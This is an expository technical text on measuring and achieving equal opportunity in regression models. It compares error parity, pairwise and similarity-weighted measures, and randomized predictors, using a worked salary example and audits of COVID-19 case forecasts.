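As the bins get narrower, the comparison of averages approaches the condition that E[Ŷ | Y = y, A = a] is the same in every group, at every *y*. This condition allows a perfect model and rules out the gap of 5 in the salary example. An auditor can check it by fitting a curve of predictions against recorded salaries for each group and comparing the curves, even if no two people have exactly the same salary.

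Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, warn that comparing average predictions can miss harmful differences in spread, just as mean parity does. People who earn 50 could get the same average prediction in both groups but have very different chances of a prediction above a cutoff of 60.

### Weighting pairs by similarity

An auditor can also compare every member of one group with every member of the other, and give more weight to pairs with similar recorded values. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, use the weight

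exp(−d²),

where *d* is the difference between the two recorded values, measured in standard deviations. In the salary example, a pair with equal salaries has a weight of 1. A pair whose salaries differ by 11.2, or one standard deviation, has a weight of 0.37.

During training, Berk and colleagues add a penalty for differences in predictions between the members of these pairs. They propose two main versions:

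- **Group penalty:** average the weighted differences over all pairs, then square the result. Differences in opposite directions can cancel out.
- **Individual penalty:** square the difference in each pair, then take the weighted average. Nothing cancels out.

Cancellation can hide large violations of equal opportunity. In the earlier example where salaries average 45 in both groups but the signal is noisier for group 1, people who earn 55 get average predictions of 50 in group 1 and 53 in group 2. For people who earn 35, the average predictions are 40 and 37. The gaps above and below 45 cancel, so the group penalty is zero even though equal opportunity fails.

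The individual penalty detects these gaps, but it is stricter than equal opportunity. If two people both earn 45 and noise in their signals leads to predictions of 40 and 50, the pair adds to the penalty, even if such differences are equally common in both directions. Equal opportunity allows these differences as long as both groups face the same distribution.

Both penalties are zero for a model that predicts the same salary for everyone, but not for a perfect model, because the member of group 2 tends to earn more even among pairs with similar salaries. In the salary example, the weighted average gap between the two members of a pair is 2.4 with perfect predictions.

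Developers therefore have to decide how much weight to give the penalty relative to accuracy. In tests on six datasets, Berk and colleagues found that individual fairness usually reduced accuracy more than group fairness did. The trade-off varied so much between datasets that they caution against general rules.

### Comparing the order of pairs

Another approach uses only the order of salaries and predictions. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, take pairs with one person from each group and check how often the person with the higher recorded value also gets the higher prediction. This should be equally likely whichever group that person belongs to:

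P(Ŷ₁ > Ŷ₂ | Y₁ > Y₂) = P(Ŷ₂ > Ŷ₁ | Y₂ > Y₁),

where 1 and 2 stand for random members of groups 1 and 2.

Under this condition, the higher earner in each pair corresponds to the borrower who repays, because the higher earner has a claim to the higher prediction. The condition requires no bins, and replacing salaries with their logarithms doesn't change it. Narasimhan and colleagues also adapt it to numerical attributes such as age, by comparing pairs in which the older person should rank higher with pairs in which the younger person should.

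One experiment predicted the undergraduate grades of 27,234 law students and compared men with women. Without a fairness constraint, the two probabilities differed by 30 percentage points. With the constraint, the difference fell to 2 points, while the mean squared error rose only from 0.142 to 0.143. But the constrained model ordered only about two thirds of these pairs correctly, compared with half for random guesses.

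Because only order matters, ranking two people in the wrong order counts the same whether their salaries differ by $1,000 or $50,000. The condition also holds exactly in the example with unequally noisy signals, so it fails to detect the same violation that the group penalty does.

Pairs are useful when there are no recorded numbers. *Comparative Separation* (2026) adapts equal opportunity for test data consisting of comparative judgments, in which people compare two items instead of scoring each one.

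### The substitutes applied to the salary example

The next table applies these measures to four models. Gaps are positive when group 2 gets higher predictions. The last two columns give a figure for each group, with group 1 first. Each figure is for high earners in that group, or for pairs in which the member of that group earns more.

| Model | Average gap at equal salaries | Gap between 40 and 50 | Gap between weighted pairs | High earners predicted above 45 | Pairs in the right order |
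|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor | 5 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 54%, 90% | 45%, 93% |
| Equal-outcome correction | −5 | −4.6 | −3.8 | 85%, 65% | 88%, 62% |
| Signal alone | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 71%, 79% | 70%, 81% |
| Perfect predictions | 0 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

All five measures show large gaps for the best predictor and the equal-outcome correction, and the direction of each gap is the same across measures. With the best predictor, someone in group 1 who earns more than someone in group 2 gets the higher prediction less than half the time.

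Only the comparison at equal salaries gives the right result for the rule that uses the signal alone. The other measures combine people with different salaries, and the two groups have different mixes of salaries. For example, when a member of group 1 earns more than a member of group 2, the difference is usually smaller than when the member of group 2 earns more, so noise is more likely to put the pair in the wrong order. A developer who adjusted this rule until both kinds of pair were equally likely to be in the right order would favour group 1 among people who earn the same.

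### Noise in the recorded value

The discussion so far assumes that recorded salaries are accurate. Xi and Yu also assume accurate labels, and let experts in each field judge whether the labels are fair. But errors in the records can make equal opportunity appear violated, even if the errors are random and equally common in both groups.

Suppose that true salaries average 40 in group 1 and 50 in group 2, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group, and that recorded salaries include random noise, also with a standard deviation of 10. A model predicts every true salary exactly. An auditor who sees only the recorded salaries selects the people recorded at 50. True salaries of 50 or more are fairly rare in group 1, so most of the people selected from that group earn less than their record shows, and their true salaries average 45. The true salaries of those selected from group 2 average 50.

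The model's predictions therefore average 45 in one group and 50 in the other, and the same gap of 5 appears at every recorded salary. The calculation is the same as for the best predictor, except that the noise is now in the record instead of the signal. In general, the gap is

(difference in group means) × (noise variance) / (true variance + noise variance).

Halving the noise to a standard deviation of 5 would reduce the gap to 2. If the signal and the record each contain independent noise with a standard deviation of 10, the rule that uses only the signal has a gap of 2.8 instead of zero.

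Payroll mistakes are only one source of such noise. Baer and colleagues argue that most outcomes include some luck that no model could predict. They accept that equal opportunity makes sense when a model's inputs are effects of the recorded value, as when programmers visit a website because they are programmers. The signal in the salary example is of this kind. But inputs usually come before the outcome, as a credit rating comes before repayment. Luck then affects the outcome but not the inputs, just as noise affects the record but not the true salary.

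One argument for equal opportunity is that a perfect model always satisfies it. Baer and colleagues reply that, in practice, the best possible prediction is the expected outcome, which generally does not satisfy it. They call equal opportunity "fundamentally unhelpful" and propose comparing people with the same expected outcome, given all their features, instead of people with the same recorded outcome.

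The alternative also has a weakness. The expected outcome is normally unknown, and if it is conditioned on group membership, the best predictor passes automatically. In the salary example, a model that predicts 45 for people in group 1 who earn 50, and 50 for people in group 2 who earn the same, would pass even though the recorded salaries are correct.

An auditor who has only the groups, recorded values and predictions cannot tell these situations apart. If true salaries and the noise in the record each had a standard deviation of 7.1, a model that returned every true salary would produce the same joint distribution as the best predictor does with accurate records. If the records are accurate, the model underestimates people in group 1 who earn 50, but if they are noisy, it correctly predicts that people recorded as earning 50 earn less. To find out which is happening, the auditor would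 need other evidence, such as a sample of payslips to compare with the payroll file.

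## Equal errors as a substitute for equal opportunity

Few people earn exactly the same amount, so many researchers compare prediction errors, Ŷ − Y, across whole groups instead of comparing people with equal earnings. An auditor can then use everyone in the data, without bins or weights.

Requiring equal errors across whole groups is a different condition from equal opportunity. For yes-or-no decisions, equal opportunity also compares error rates between groups, but only among people with the same recorded label.

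### Four ways to compare errors

The four main versions are as follows, where *loss* means any measure of how bad an error is, such as its square:

- **Equal average errors:** E[Ŷ − Y | A = a] is the same in every group.
- **Bounded group loss:** E[loss | A = a] ≤ ζ in every group, for some chosen cap ζ.
- **Accuracy parity:** E[(Ŷ − Y)² | A = a] is the same in every group.
- **Error parity:** (Ŷ − Y) ⊥ A, so the whole distribution of errors is the same in every group.

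Error parity implies equal average errors and accuracy parity, but neither of these implies error parity.

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) proposed equal average errors and equal average predictions across groups as conditions for linear regression. Berk and colleagues call the two conditions "balanced residuals" and "equal means". Equal average errors is a weak condition, since overpredictions for some members of a group can cancel out underpredictions for others. A least-squares regression that has group membership as an input always meets it on its training data, because the average error is zero in every group.

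*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) raises another objection. A model that gives everybody the same prediction treats everybody equally, yet the measure can still indicate discrimination. In the salary example, predicting 45 for everyone gives average errors of +5 in group 1 and −5 in group 2.

Agarwal and colleagues use two definitions of fairness, full parity and bounded group loss. For bounded group loss, they minimise the overall loss while keeping every group's loss below a cap, and show that this reduces to ordinary training with different weights on different people. This problem is equivalent to minimising the loss of the worst-off group while keeping the overall loss low.

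Accuracy parity is the subject of Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*. They prove that the gap between two groups' mean squared errors is at most

8M² × TV + 3M × D.

Here *M* is a limit on the absolute size of recorded values and predictions. *TV* is the total variation distance between the groups' recorded values, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. *D* is the average gap between the groups' mean predictions at equal recorded values. The data determine *TV*, but a developer can reduce *D* by moving the model closer to equal opportunity.

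The bound can be very loose. If the salaries in the example all lay between 0 and 100 and were measured from the midpoint, *M* would be 50 and the first term alone would be about 7,700, whereas the actual gap for the best predictor is zero.

Chi and colleagues' method trains two models against each other. The first turns each person's information into a set of features, and the second predicts the person's group from those features and the person's recorded value. The first is trained to make the group as hard as possible to predict while still allowing accurate predictions of the recorded value. At the ideal solution, the features are independent of group given the recorded value, so predictions based on them satisfy equal opportunity.

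They tested two versions on five datasets, including the law-school and crime data. The more stable version reduced the gap in errors more than bounded group loss did, but it greatly reduced accuracy on the law-school data.

### A test for error parity

*Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019) defined error parity and called it "equalized residuals". Gursoy and Kakadiaris turned the condition into a three-step audit.

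1. **Choose an error measure.** The simplest is Ŷ − Y. Alternatives include absolute, squared and percentage errors.

2. **Compare the distributions.** The k-sample Anderson–Darling test checks whether the errors of several groups could all come from one distribution. It is more sensitive to differences in the tails than a test based on the KS distance. If it finds no significant difference, Gursoy and Kakadiaris call the model fair.

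3. **Find out what differs.** If the test does find a difference, permutation tests compare each pair of groups. A computer shuffles the group labels thousands of times and checks how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. It does this separately for the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the errors.

Suppose a model sets credit limits for men and women. A higher mean error for men would mean that their limits are more generous relative to the correct amounts. A higher variance would mean that their limits are less consistent. Positive skewness would indicate that a few men get far too much credit, and high kurtosis would indicate that extreme errors are common.

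The choice of error measure can change the result. In the salary example, the best predictor's typical error is 7.1 in both groups, but this is 18 per cent of the average salary in group 1 and 14 per cent in group 2. Gursoy and Kakadiaris recommend repeating the analysis for every plausible measure.

Their rule for calling a model fair is harder to defend, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. They suggest that the method works well even with small samples, since ten people can be enough for a result significant at the 1 per cent level. But with so few people, such a result is unlikely even when the unfairness is large.

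In the salary example, the equal-outcome correction produces average errors of +5 in group 1 and −5 in group 2. With five people from each group, a permutation test of the averages would reach the 1 per cent level only if the five highest errors all belonged to the same group. This would happen about one time in six, so the test would usually miss the difference. To show that errors are nearly equal, an auditor has to choose a tolerable difference and collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

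### Errors in COVID-19 forecasts

Gursoy and Kakadiaris tried their procedure on forecasts of weekly new COVID-19 cases in US counties in 2021. The forecasts came from a federal programme that collected predictions from over 20 partners and combined them into an ensemble. The study covered the ensemble and the four individual models with the most complete predictions.

They labelled 2,494 counties "white" because their share of non-Hispanic white residents was above the national share of just under 60 per cent, and the other 648 "non-white". They used percentage errors because county populations differ so much, and left out weeks in which a county had fewer than 100 new cases. This left at least 44,000 predictions for each model, 76 per cent of them for white counties.

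The Anderson–Darling test rejected error parity for all five models at the 1 per cent level. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the percentage errors, with white counties first.

| Model | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia University | −9, −6 | 40, 46 |
| Facebook | −30, −16 | 39, 46 |
| Johns Hopkins | 0, 6 | 59, 112 |
| University of Virginia | 0, 3 | 55, 66 |
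| Ensemble | −10, −6 | 33, 36 |

Relative to actual case numbers, every model's predictions were lower for white counties than for non-white ones. Errors varied more in non-white counties, and the difference was significant for every model except Virginia's. The skewness of the errors differed significantly between the two groups only for the ensemble. Kurtosis did not differ significantly for any model, even Johns Hopkins's, for which the two values were 940 and 1,550.

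The study doesn't establish which group was worse off. Low forecasts could have led to fewer health resources for white counties, but also to looser restrictions. Gursoy and Kakadiaris suggest that a considerable part of the ensemble's underprediction came from forecasts of exactly zero cases. They present the study as motivation for further work rather than conclusive evidence.

The cutoff of 100 cases may also have affected the results. It keeps a week in which a county unexpectedly reported 120 cases but drops one in which it unexpectedly reported 80, so the remaining forecasts look too low on average. The effect is strongest in counties with few cases, so it would create a difference between the groups if one contained more of these counties.

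The permutation tests have a further problem. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, show that shuffling labels tests whether two distributions are identical in every respect. If the variances differ, a test of the means alone can reject equal means far too often. With the Johns Hopkins standard deviations and the study's group sizes, a test at the 1 per cent level would reject them about 6 per cent of the time when the means were equal. The remedy is to divide the difference in means by its standard error before comparing it with the shuffled data.

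That correction alone would not overturn the Johns Hopkins result, because the sample is so large. But the predictions for each model come from only about 3,100 counties, and a county's errors in neighbouring weeks are probably related. If the tests treat these errors as independent, they overstate the evidence.

A later audit, *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025), covered 36 models from July 2020 to October 2022. With controls for age, some health conditions and state, errors per resident were higher in counties with larger Hispanic populations, lower in those with larger Asian populations and slightly lower in those with larger Black populations. The error measure doesn't distinguish forecasts that were too high from those that were too low.

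### Why equal errors do not imply equal opportunity

Gursoy and Kakadiaris state that error parity conforms to the principle of equal opportunity. But their test compares errors without holding recorded values fixed. The salary example shows that neither error parity nor equal opportunity implies the other.

**Error parity without equal opportunity.** The best predictor's error depends only on the noise and on how far a salary is from its group's mean. Both have the same distribution in each group, so error parity holds exactly. Yet at every salary, the average prediction is 5 lower in group 1 than in group 2. More data would not help the test detect this gap, because the errors have the same distribution in both groups.

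The most accurate straight-line rule that uses only the signal satisfies equal opportunity but not error parity. It pulls predictions toward the overall mean, so its average errors are 2.2 in group 1 and −2.2 in group 2. With a few hundred people in each group, the Anderson–Darling test would almost certainly reject this rule.

The next table adds some simpler models. The gap is how much more group 2 gets at equal salaries. Every model has the same mean squared error in both groups.

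| Model | Gap at equal salaries | Average error (group 1, group 2) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor | 5 | 0, 0 | 50 |
| Group mean for everyone | 10 | 0, 0 | 100 |
| Best rule using the signal alone | 0 | 2.2, −2.2 | 55.6 |
| 45 for everyone | 0 | 5, −5 | 125 |
| Equal-outcome correction | −5 | 5, −5 | 75 |
| The signal itself, unadjusted | 0 | 0, 0 | 100 |

A model that predicts 40 for everyone in group 1 and 50 for everyone in group 2 satisfies error parity. Its predictions depend only on group, but its errors have the same distribution in both groups because salaries vary in the same way around the two means. Accuracy parity is even less informative, since all six models satisfy it.

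The unadjusted signal satisfies both error parity and equal opportunity because its error is noise that is independent of salary and group. In general, the two conditions are equivalent if errors are independent of recorded values within each group, because the errors at each recorded value then have the same distribution as in the group as a whole.

Unless the best predictor is perfect, its errors are correlated with the recorded value. The errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, so their covariance with the recorded value is minus their variance, which is −50 in the salary example. The unadjusted signal avoids this correlation, but its mean squared error is 100 instead of 50.

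If recorded values have the same distribution in both groups, equal opportunity implies error parity, but error parity can still hold without equal opportunity. Suppose salaries are normal with mean 45 and standard deviation 10 in both groups, and a model halves everyone's distance from 45 in group 1 and increases it by half in group 2. The errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5 in both groups, but people who earn 55 get a prediction of 50 in group 1 and 60 in group 2.

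Equal errors can substitute for equal opportunity if the auditor compares people with the same recorded value. Among people who earn 45, the error is the prediction minus 45, so if two groups have the same distribution of errors, they also have the same distribution of predictions. *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending* (2019) partly follows this approach by adapting Berk and colleagues' comparison of pairs with similar recorded values, using errors instead of predictions.

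With this change, the gap for perfect predictions in the salary example falls from 2.4 to zero. But the best rule using only the signal has a gap of 1.1, because the paired salaries are similar, not identical. Comparing every pair is also impractical for health plans with millions of members.

### When to compare errors

Comparing errors suits questions about how well a system serves each group. Agarwal and colleagues cite speech and face recognition, where users mainly need the system to work. *Algorithmic fairness in pandemic forecasting* recommends checking that forecasts are about equally accurate for different groups. The developers of a Google–Harvard COVID-19 model, for instance, divided counties into quartiles by age, income, race and other variables, and compared percentage errors between quartiles.

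Average errors also show whether a group as a whole pays too much or too little. *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* uses the example of car insurance, where young people have higher claims. If average prices must be the same at every age, older customers generally pay more than they cost and younger ones pay less. Requiring average errors to be the same at every age prevents this.

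Sometimes both questions matter and the answers conflict. Suppose the amounts in the salary example are insurance costs, and each customer pays the predicted cost. With the best predictor, each group's total payments equal its total costs, but group 2 customers pay 5 more than group 1 customers with the same costs. With the best rule that uses only the signal, customers with the same costs face the same prices, but group 1 pays 2.2 more per person than it costs and group 2 pays 2.2 less.

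A supporter of equal opportunity would object to the first arrangement. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) connects comparisons at equal outcomes with *horizontal equity*, the principle of treating people alike when they are alike in the relevant respect. Someone who thinks each group should cover its own costs would object to the second arrangement. Error parity reflects this view, so a developer who uses it as a technical substitute for equal opportunity also changes the moral standard.

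In either case, the sign of the error matters. An overprediction of 5 benefits someone if the prediction sets their salary but harms them if it sets their premium. Squared and absolute errors drop the sign, so the best rule using the signal alone would pass a test for equal absolute errors even though it favours one group on average and harms the other. Gursoy and Kakadiaris therefore expect that absolute errors will rarely be relevant in practice.

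### Equal losses and worse predictions

A developer can equalise losses by making predictions worse for the group with the smaller loss. In the earlier example, where salaries average 45 in both groups but the signal is noisier for group 1, the best predictor has a mean squared error of 50 in group 1 and 20 in group 2. No model can do better for group 1 with the same information. Accuracy parity therefore requires raising the error in group 2 to at least 50, for example by adding random numbers to the predictions for that group, which helps nobody in group 1.

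Bounded group loss avoids the problem because it sets a maximum error instead of requiring equal errors. With a cap of 50, the best predictor already passes. With a cap of 40, no model can pass, so the developer learns that group 1 needs better data. A second signal of the same quality, with independent noise, would lower that group's error to about 33. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using the cap as a diagnostic in this way. But the developer still has to decide what level of error is acceptable, and some groups may have outcomes that are harder to predict even with good data.

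In *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization*, Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues (2026) give a real example of losses becoming more equal because they rose. They trained a model to forecast county case numbers and penalized it whenever its errors were significantly related to a county's racial makeup. The table shows the average loss per 1,000 residents, with counties grouped by their largest racial or ethnic group.

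| Largest group | Counties | Loss without penalty | Loss with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6 | 0.48 | 1.74 |
| Black | 127 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Hispanic | 126 | 2.78 | 3.60 |
| White | 2,825 | 2.55 | 3.19 |

Losses rose in all four groups and more than tripled in the Asian counties. Awasthi and colleagues explain that their method came closer to parity than competing methods because it considerably increased the errors for Asian and Black counties, whose forecasts had been the most accurate.

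With the penalty, the difference in average loss between Asian and white counties was no longer statistically significant, which Awasthi and colleagues count as parity for that pair. But the average loss in white counties was still 1.8 times that in Asian counties, and with only six Asian counties, even a large difference may not be statistically significant.

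## Whether a regression model can satisfy equal opportunity

A model always satisfies equal opportunity if it predicts every recorded value perfectly or predicts the same value for everybody. In the salary example, the rule that uses only the signal also satisfies it, and that rule is useful though imperfect. In other cases there may be no useful model that satisfies Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, even for a developer who knows the exact joint distribution of groups, features and recorded values, so more data would not help.

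### Linear models

In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang start with a model in which a feature *X*, such as years of experience, helps to determine the recorded value:

X = qA + E_X,

Y = cX + kA + E.

Here *q* is the effect of group on the feature, *c* is the effect of the feature on the recorded value, and *k* is the effect of group through unrecorded factors. The noise terms *E_X* and *E* are independent of each other and of the group. The prediction is also linear, Ŷ = αA + βX.

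Suppose the feature affects the recorded value, the recorded value depends on group, and the noise terms have smooth, positive densities. If at most one noise term is normal, no linear prediction that uses the feature (β ≠ 0) satisfies equal opportunity.

In the proof, *A* is a continuous quantity, such as age. Under equal opportunity, the logarithm of the joint density of *A*, *Ŷ* and *Y* is the sum of one term without *Ŷ* and another without *A*. In the linear model, this means that the log densities of *E* and *E_X* must have the same curvature, up to a constant factor. *Y* appears in only one of the two expressions for these curvatures, so both curvatures must be constant, which is true only of normal distributions.

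When both noise terms are normal, exactly one ratio of coefficients works:

α/β = (ck × var(E_X) − q × var(E)) / (c² × var(E_X) + var(E)).

The salary example fits this formula if *A* is 0 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. Signals average 40 and 50, so *q* is 10, and their variance is 200. The best predictor weights the signal and the group mean by 0.5 each, so *c* is 0.5 and *k* is 5. The remaining variance is 50. The numerator is 500 − 500 = 0, so group membership must have no weight.

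A fair rule sometimes has to use group membership. Suppose CVs in group 1 understate pay by 4 at every salary. The ratio is then −4, so a fair rule has to subtract 4 from each signal in group 2 or add 4 to each signal in group 1, which is equivalent apart from a constant. A rule that ignored group membership would give people in group 1 lower predictions than people in group 2 with the same salary.

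The signal-only rule in the salary example would work even if the noise were not normal, because signals are independent of group at each salary (X ⊥ A | Y). This does not contradict the theorem, because the signal is an effect of salary, and without normal noise the model above would no longer describe the data.

### The best fair predictor for normal data

For several features, del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, assume that features, sensitive attribute and recorded value are jointly normal. Equal opportunity for a linear predictor then reduces to one condition on covariances:

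Cov(Ŷ, A | Y) = 0.

In other words, prediction and group must be uncorrelated among people with the same recorded value. The best linear predictor that meets this condition takes two steps. For each feature, compute

C = [Cov(X, A) Var(Y) − Cov(A, Y) Cov(X, Y)] / [Var(A) Var(Y) − Cov(A, Y)²].

This is the coefficient of *A* in a regression of the feature on both *A* and *Y*, so it measures how the feature varies with group at equal recorded values. Then replace each feature with

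Z = X − C × A

and run an ordinary regression of *Y* on the corrected features. The published solution lacks the minus sign in front of *C*, although its own constraint requires one.

With the understated CVs, *C* is 4. The correction restores the original signals up to a constant, and the mean squared error is 55.6, the same as for the signal-only rule in the original example.

When the data are not normally distributed, the covariance condition is weaker than equal opportunity because it does not control differences in spread. The full condition can also be hard to compute. Del Barrio and colleagues cite a result by Woodworth and colleagues that finding the best linear predictor can take time exponential in the size of the problem, even when only the sign of the prediction has to be fair.

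### Models that make no random choices

Tang and Zhang also give a condition for any *deterministic* model, meaning one that always gives the same prediction for the same group and features. Let f(a, x) be the model's prediction, and define

Q(a, y, ŷ) = ∫ δ(ŷ − f(a, x)) p(x | a, y) dx.

The delta function δ restricts the integral to the features that lead to the prediction *ŷ*, and the integral adds up how common those features are among people in group *a* with recorded value *y*. Equal opportunity holds exactly when *Q* is the same in every group, for every *y* and every *ŷ*.

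This condition restates the definition of equal opportunity for a deterministic model, so it does not prove that fair models are rare, but it does show why they are hard to find. The same function *f* has to balance the groups at every recorded value, and minimising prediction error does not lead it to do so.

The earlier example with unequally noisy signals has no solution of this kind. Salaries average 45 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise in the signal has a variance of 100 in group 1 and 25 in group 2. If people who earn the same are to get the same average prediction under the groups' prediction rules, f₁ and f₂, then f₂(x) must equal the average of f₁ over signals scattered around *x* with variance 75, the difference between the two noise variances. The squared predictions must match too, so f₂(x)² must equal the average of f₁² over the same signals. But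 the square of an average equals the average of the squares only when the values being averaged don't vary, so f₁ and f₂ must both be constant.

### Adding randomness

A developer can solve this example by making group 2's signals worse. Adding random noise with a variance of 75 gives signals the same distribution in both groups at each salary. The rule

Ŷ = 45 + 0.5 × (signal − 45)

then satisfies equal opportunity exactly. Its mean squared error is 50 in both groups, compared with 20 in group 2 for the best predictor. No fair rule can do better, because equal opportunity implies equal errors when salaries have the same distribution in both groups, and no rule can get below 50 in group 1.

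Tang and Zhang state a general theorem that, under mild conditions, some "non-trivial" randomized predictor satisfies equal opportunity. Here "non-trivial" means only that the prediction depends on group or features, so a useless predictor could qualify, such as one that bases predicted salary on the last digit of someone's phone number.

The theorem also requires stronger conditions than the published ones. Suppose a model's only inputs are a worker's group and whether the worker has a degree, and that every worker earns 30, 50 or 70.

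| Salary | Share with a degree, group 1 | Share with a degree, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20% | 20% |
| 50 | 50% | 70% |
| 70 | 80% | 80% |

In a randomized model, the probability of a prediction above some threshold can depend on a person's group and whether they have a degree. For the groups to match at salaries of 30 and 70, people with a degree must have the same probability in both groups, and so must people without one. But the groups then match at 50 only if the probability is also the same with and without a degree, so the predictions contain no information about salary.

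The published proof fails in such cases because its last step rescales each person's probabilities to add up to 1. The scaling factor depends on group and features, so rescaling can destroy the balance between the groups. The problem also arises with continuous data. For example, if each person's signal is their salary plus normally distributed noise, except that in group 2 each dollar of salary above $45,000 raises the signal by two dollars, then no randomized rule that uses the signal satisfies equal opportunity.

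The degree example would have a solution if there were only two salary levels, because the model could adjust the probabilities to match the groups at both levels. This is why randomization works reliably for yes-or-no labels. Each additional recorded value adds a condition the model must meet but gives it no more information.

### The price of randomness

As with Agarwal and colleagues' mixtures of models, people with identical information can get different predictions. In the solution to the example with unequally noisy signals, the predicted salaries of two members of group 2 with the same CV differ by about $4,900 on average. If the amounts were insurance premiums, customers with identical information would pay different prices for the same cover.

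The random part also applies to only one group. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) similarly argues that in yes-or-no decisions, when the random odds differ by group, people in one group cannot get the odds offered to the other.

A company could calculate the random number from a person's own data, so that people with identical data always got the same prediction. But two people whose signals differed by a dollar could then get very different predictions. Tang and Zhang also warn that misuse may turn randomized predictions back into deterministic ones, which are generally unfair. For example, an employer could run the model ten times and offer the lowest salary it predicted.

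They conclude that decisions with high stakes for individuals need finer standards of fairness than group criteria. This objection is stronger for salaries than for loans, because a lender can limit its coin tosses to applicants near the cutoff, while the noise in the salary example affects everyone in group 2.

### The trade-off between fairness and information

Developers who can't achieve equal opportunity exactly, or don't want to pay for it, can accept a small violation. Xu measures this trade-off with *mutual information*, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Utility and violation are

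u = I(Ŷ; Y) and v = I(Ŷ; A | Y).

We can measure a model's utility by how much information the prediction gives about the recorded value, and its violation of equal opportunity by how much information the prediction gives about someone's group once we know the recorded value. The *Pareto frontier* is the highest possible utility for each permitted level of violation.

Choosing at random between two models gives a point on the straight line between their utilities and violations, provided the output includes the result of the coin toss. For instance, using each model half the time gives the average of their utilities and the average of their violations. The best mixtures therefore fill in any dips in the frontier for deterministic models. Mixing two models is enough to reach any point on the resulting frontier, or at least to get as close to it as the developer likes.

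The filled-in frontier is concave, so each further reduction in violation lowers utility by at least as much as the previous one. Mixing models cannot create exact equal opportunity, because violations are never negative and a mixture therefore has zero violation only if both of its models do. The noise in group 2's signals works differently because it stays hidden. Anyone who saw the random numbers could subtract them and recover the original difference between the groups.

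Xu also shows that if features are independent of group given the recorded value (X ⊥ A | Y) and every group is represented across the whole range of recorded values, requiring exact equal opportunity reduces accuracy as much as ignoring group membership does. This is because any fair model's rule for one group can be applied to everybody. At each recorded value, features have the same distribution in all groups, so predictions keep the distribution they had before. The new model is just as accurate but does not use group membership.

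The theorem is about mutual information, but the argument also applies to squared error. The next table compares the two salary examples. The figures for the model that ignores the group come from the best straight-line fit. In the original example, a curve would lower the error by less than 0.1.

| Mean squared error | Original salary example | Unequally noisy signals |
|---|---|---|
| Best predictor | 50 | 35 |
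| Ignoring the group | 55.6 | 38.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 55.6 | 50 |
| Equal outcome | 75 | 35.9 |

In the original example, salaries differ between groups but the signals are equally informative, so satisfying equal opportunity reduces accuracy less than satisfying equal outcome. When the signals are noisier for one group, equal opportunity reduces accuracy far more than equal outcome does, and a model that ignores group membership does not satisfy equal opportunity.

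Xu's experiments use discrete labels, such as whether a bank customer subscribes to a deposit, or which of 20 occupations a person has. In the bank data, models kept most of their utility as the violation shrank, then lost it quickly as the violation approached zero. The training method estimates mutual information by counting cases for each combination of prediction, label and group. This isn't possible when almost every recorded value is unique, so neither the method nor the results apply directly to salaries.

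Decision makers may also have reason not to want equal opportunity. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) proves that, for almost every distribution in a broad class, any decision policy that satisfies equal opportunity is "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other feasible policy is better by every measure of utility under consideration. The theorem is about decisions such as admissions, so it is most relevant to regression when the predicted number directly determines what people get.

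### Training with resampled groups

Several methods train regression models to satisfy equal opportunity approximately. Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, start by giving each person an artificial group. They draw it at random from the distribution of groups among people with the same recorded value, without using the prediction.

In the salary example, 18 per cent of people who earn 60 belong to group 1. Anyone who earns 60 therefore has an 18 per cent chance of being assigned to artificial group 1, whichever group they are really in. At this salary, the best predictor's predictions average 50 and 55 for the two real groups and about 54 for both artificial groups.

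Predictions always satisfy equal opportunity with respect to the artificial groups. They satisfy it for the real groups exactly when

(Ŷ, A, Y) and (Ŷ, Ã, Y) have the same distribution,

where *Ã* is the artificial group. Romano and colleagues add a penalty for differences between these two distributions to the usual training loss. The method suits continuous outcomes because it never needs two people with the same salary. It needs only an estimate of how the mix of groups changes with salary.

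Romano and colleagues also use the artificial groups to test for violations. According to a review published by the NeurIPS conference, the experiments showed lower prediction error and better results on this test.

The joint distribution of several sensitive attributes, such as race, sex and age, is difficult to estimate at each recorded outcome. *FairICP* (Lai and Guan, 2025) avoids this estimation by shuffling people's existing combinations of attributes in a way that accounts for their recorded outcomes. A second model is trained to distinguish the real combinations from the shuffled ones, and the main model is trained to make this difficult.

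### Penalties on dependence

A developer can also penalize a direct measure of how much predictions depend on group at the same recorded value, as Mary and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019. When Tang and Zhang tried this penalty on simulated data with normal noise and nonlinear relationships, the predictions still clearly depended on group within narrow ranges of the recorded value. If no deterministic model can satisfy equal opportunity, a penalty can reduce the violation but can't eliminate it.

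Tang and Zhang's own method gives the model a random number as an extra input and penalizes a different measure of dependence. They compared it with deterministic training on simulated data with non-normal noise. A statistical test detected violations by the deterministic neural network almost every time, but often found none for the randomized one. The randomized network's results held only when the test set was not too large compared with the 200 training examples, which suggests that smaller violations remained.

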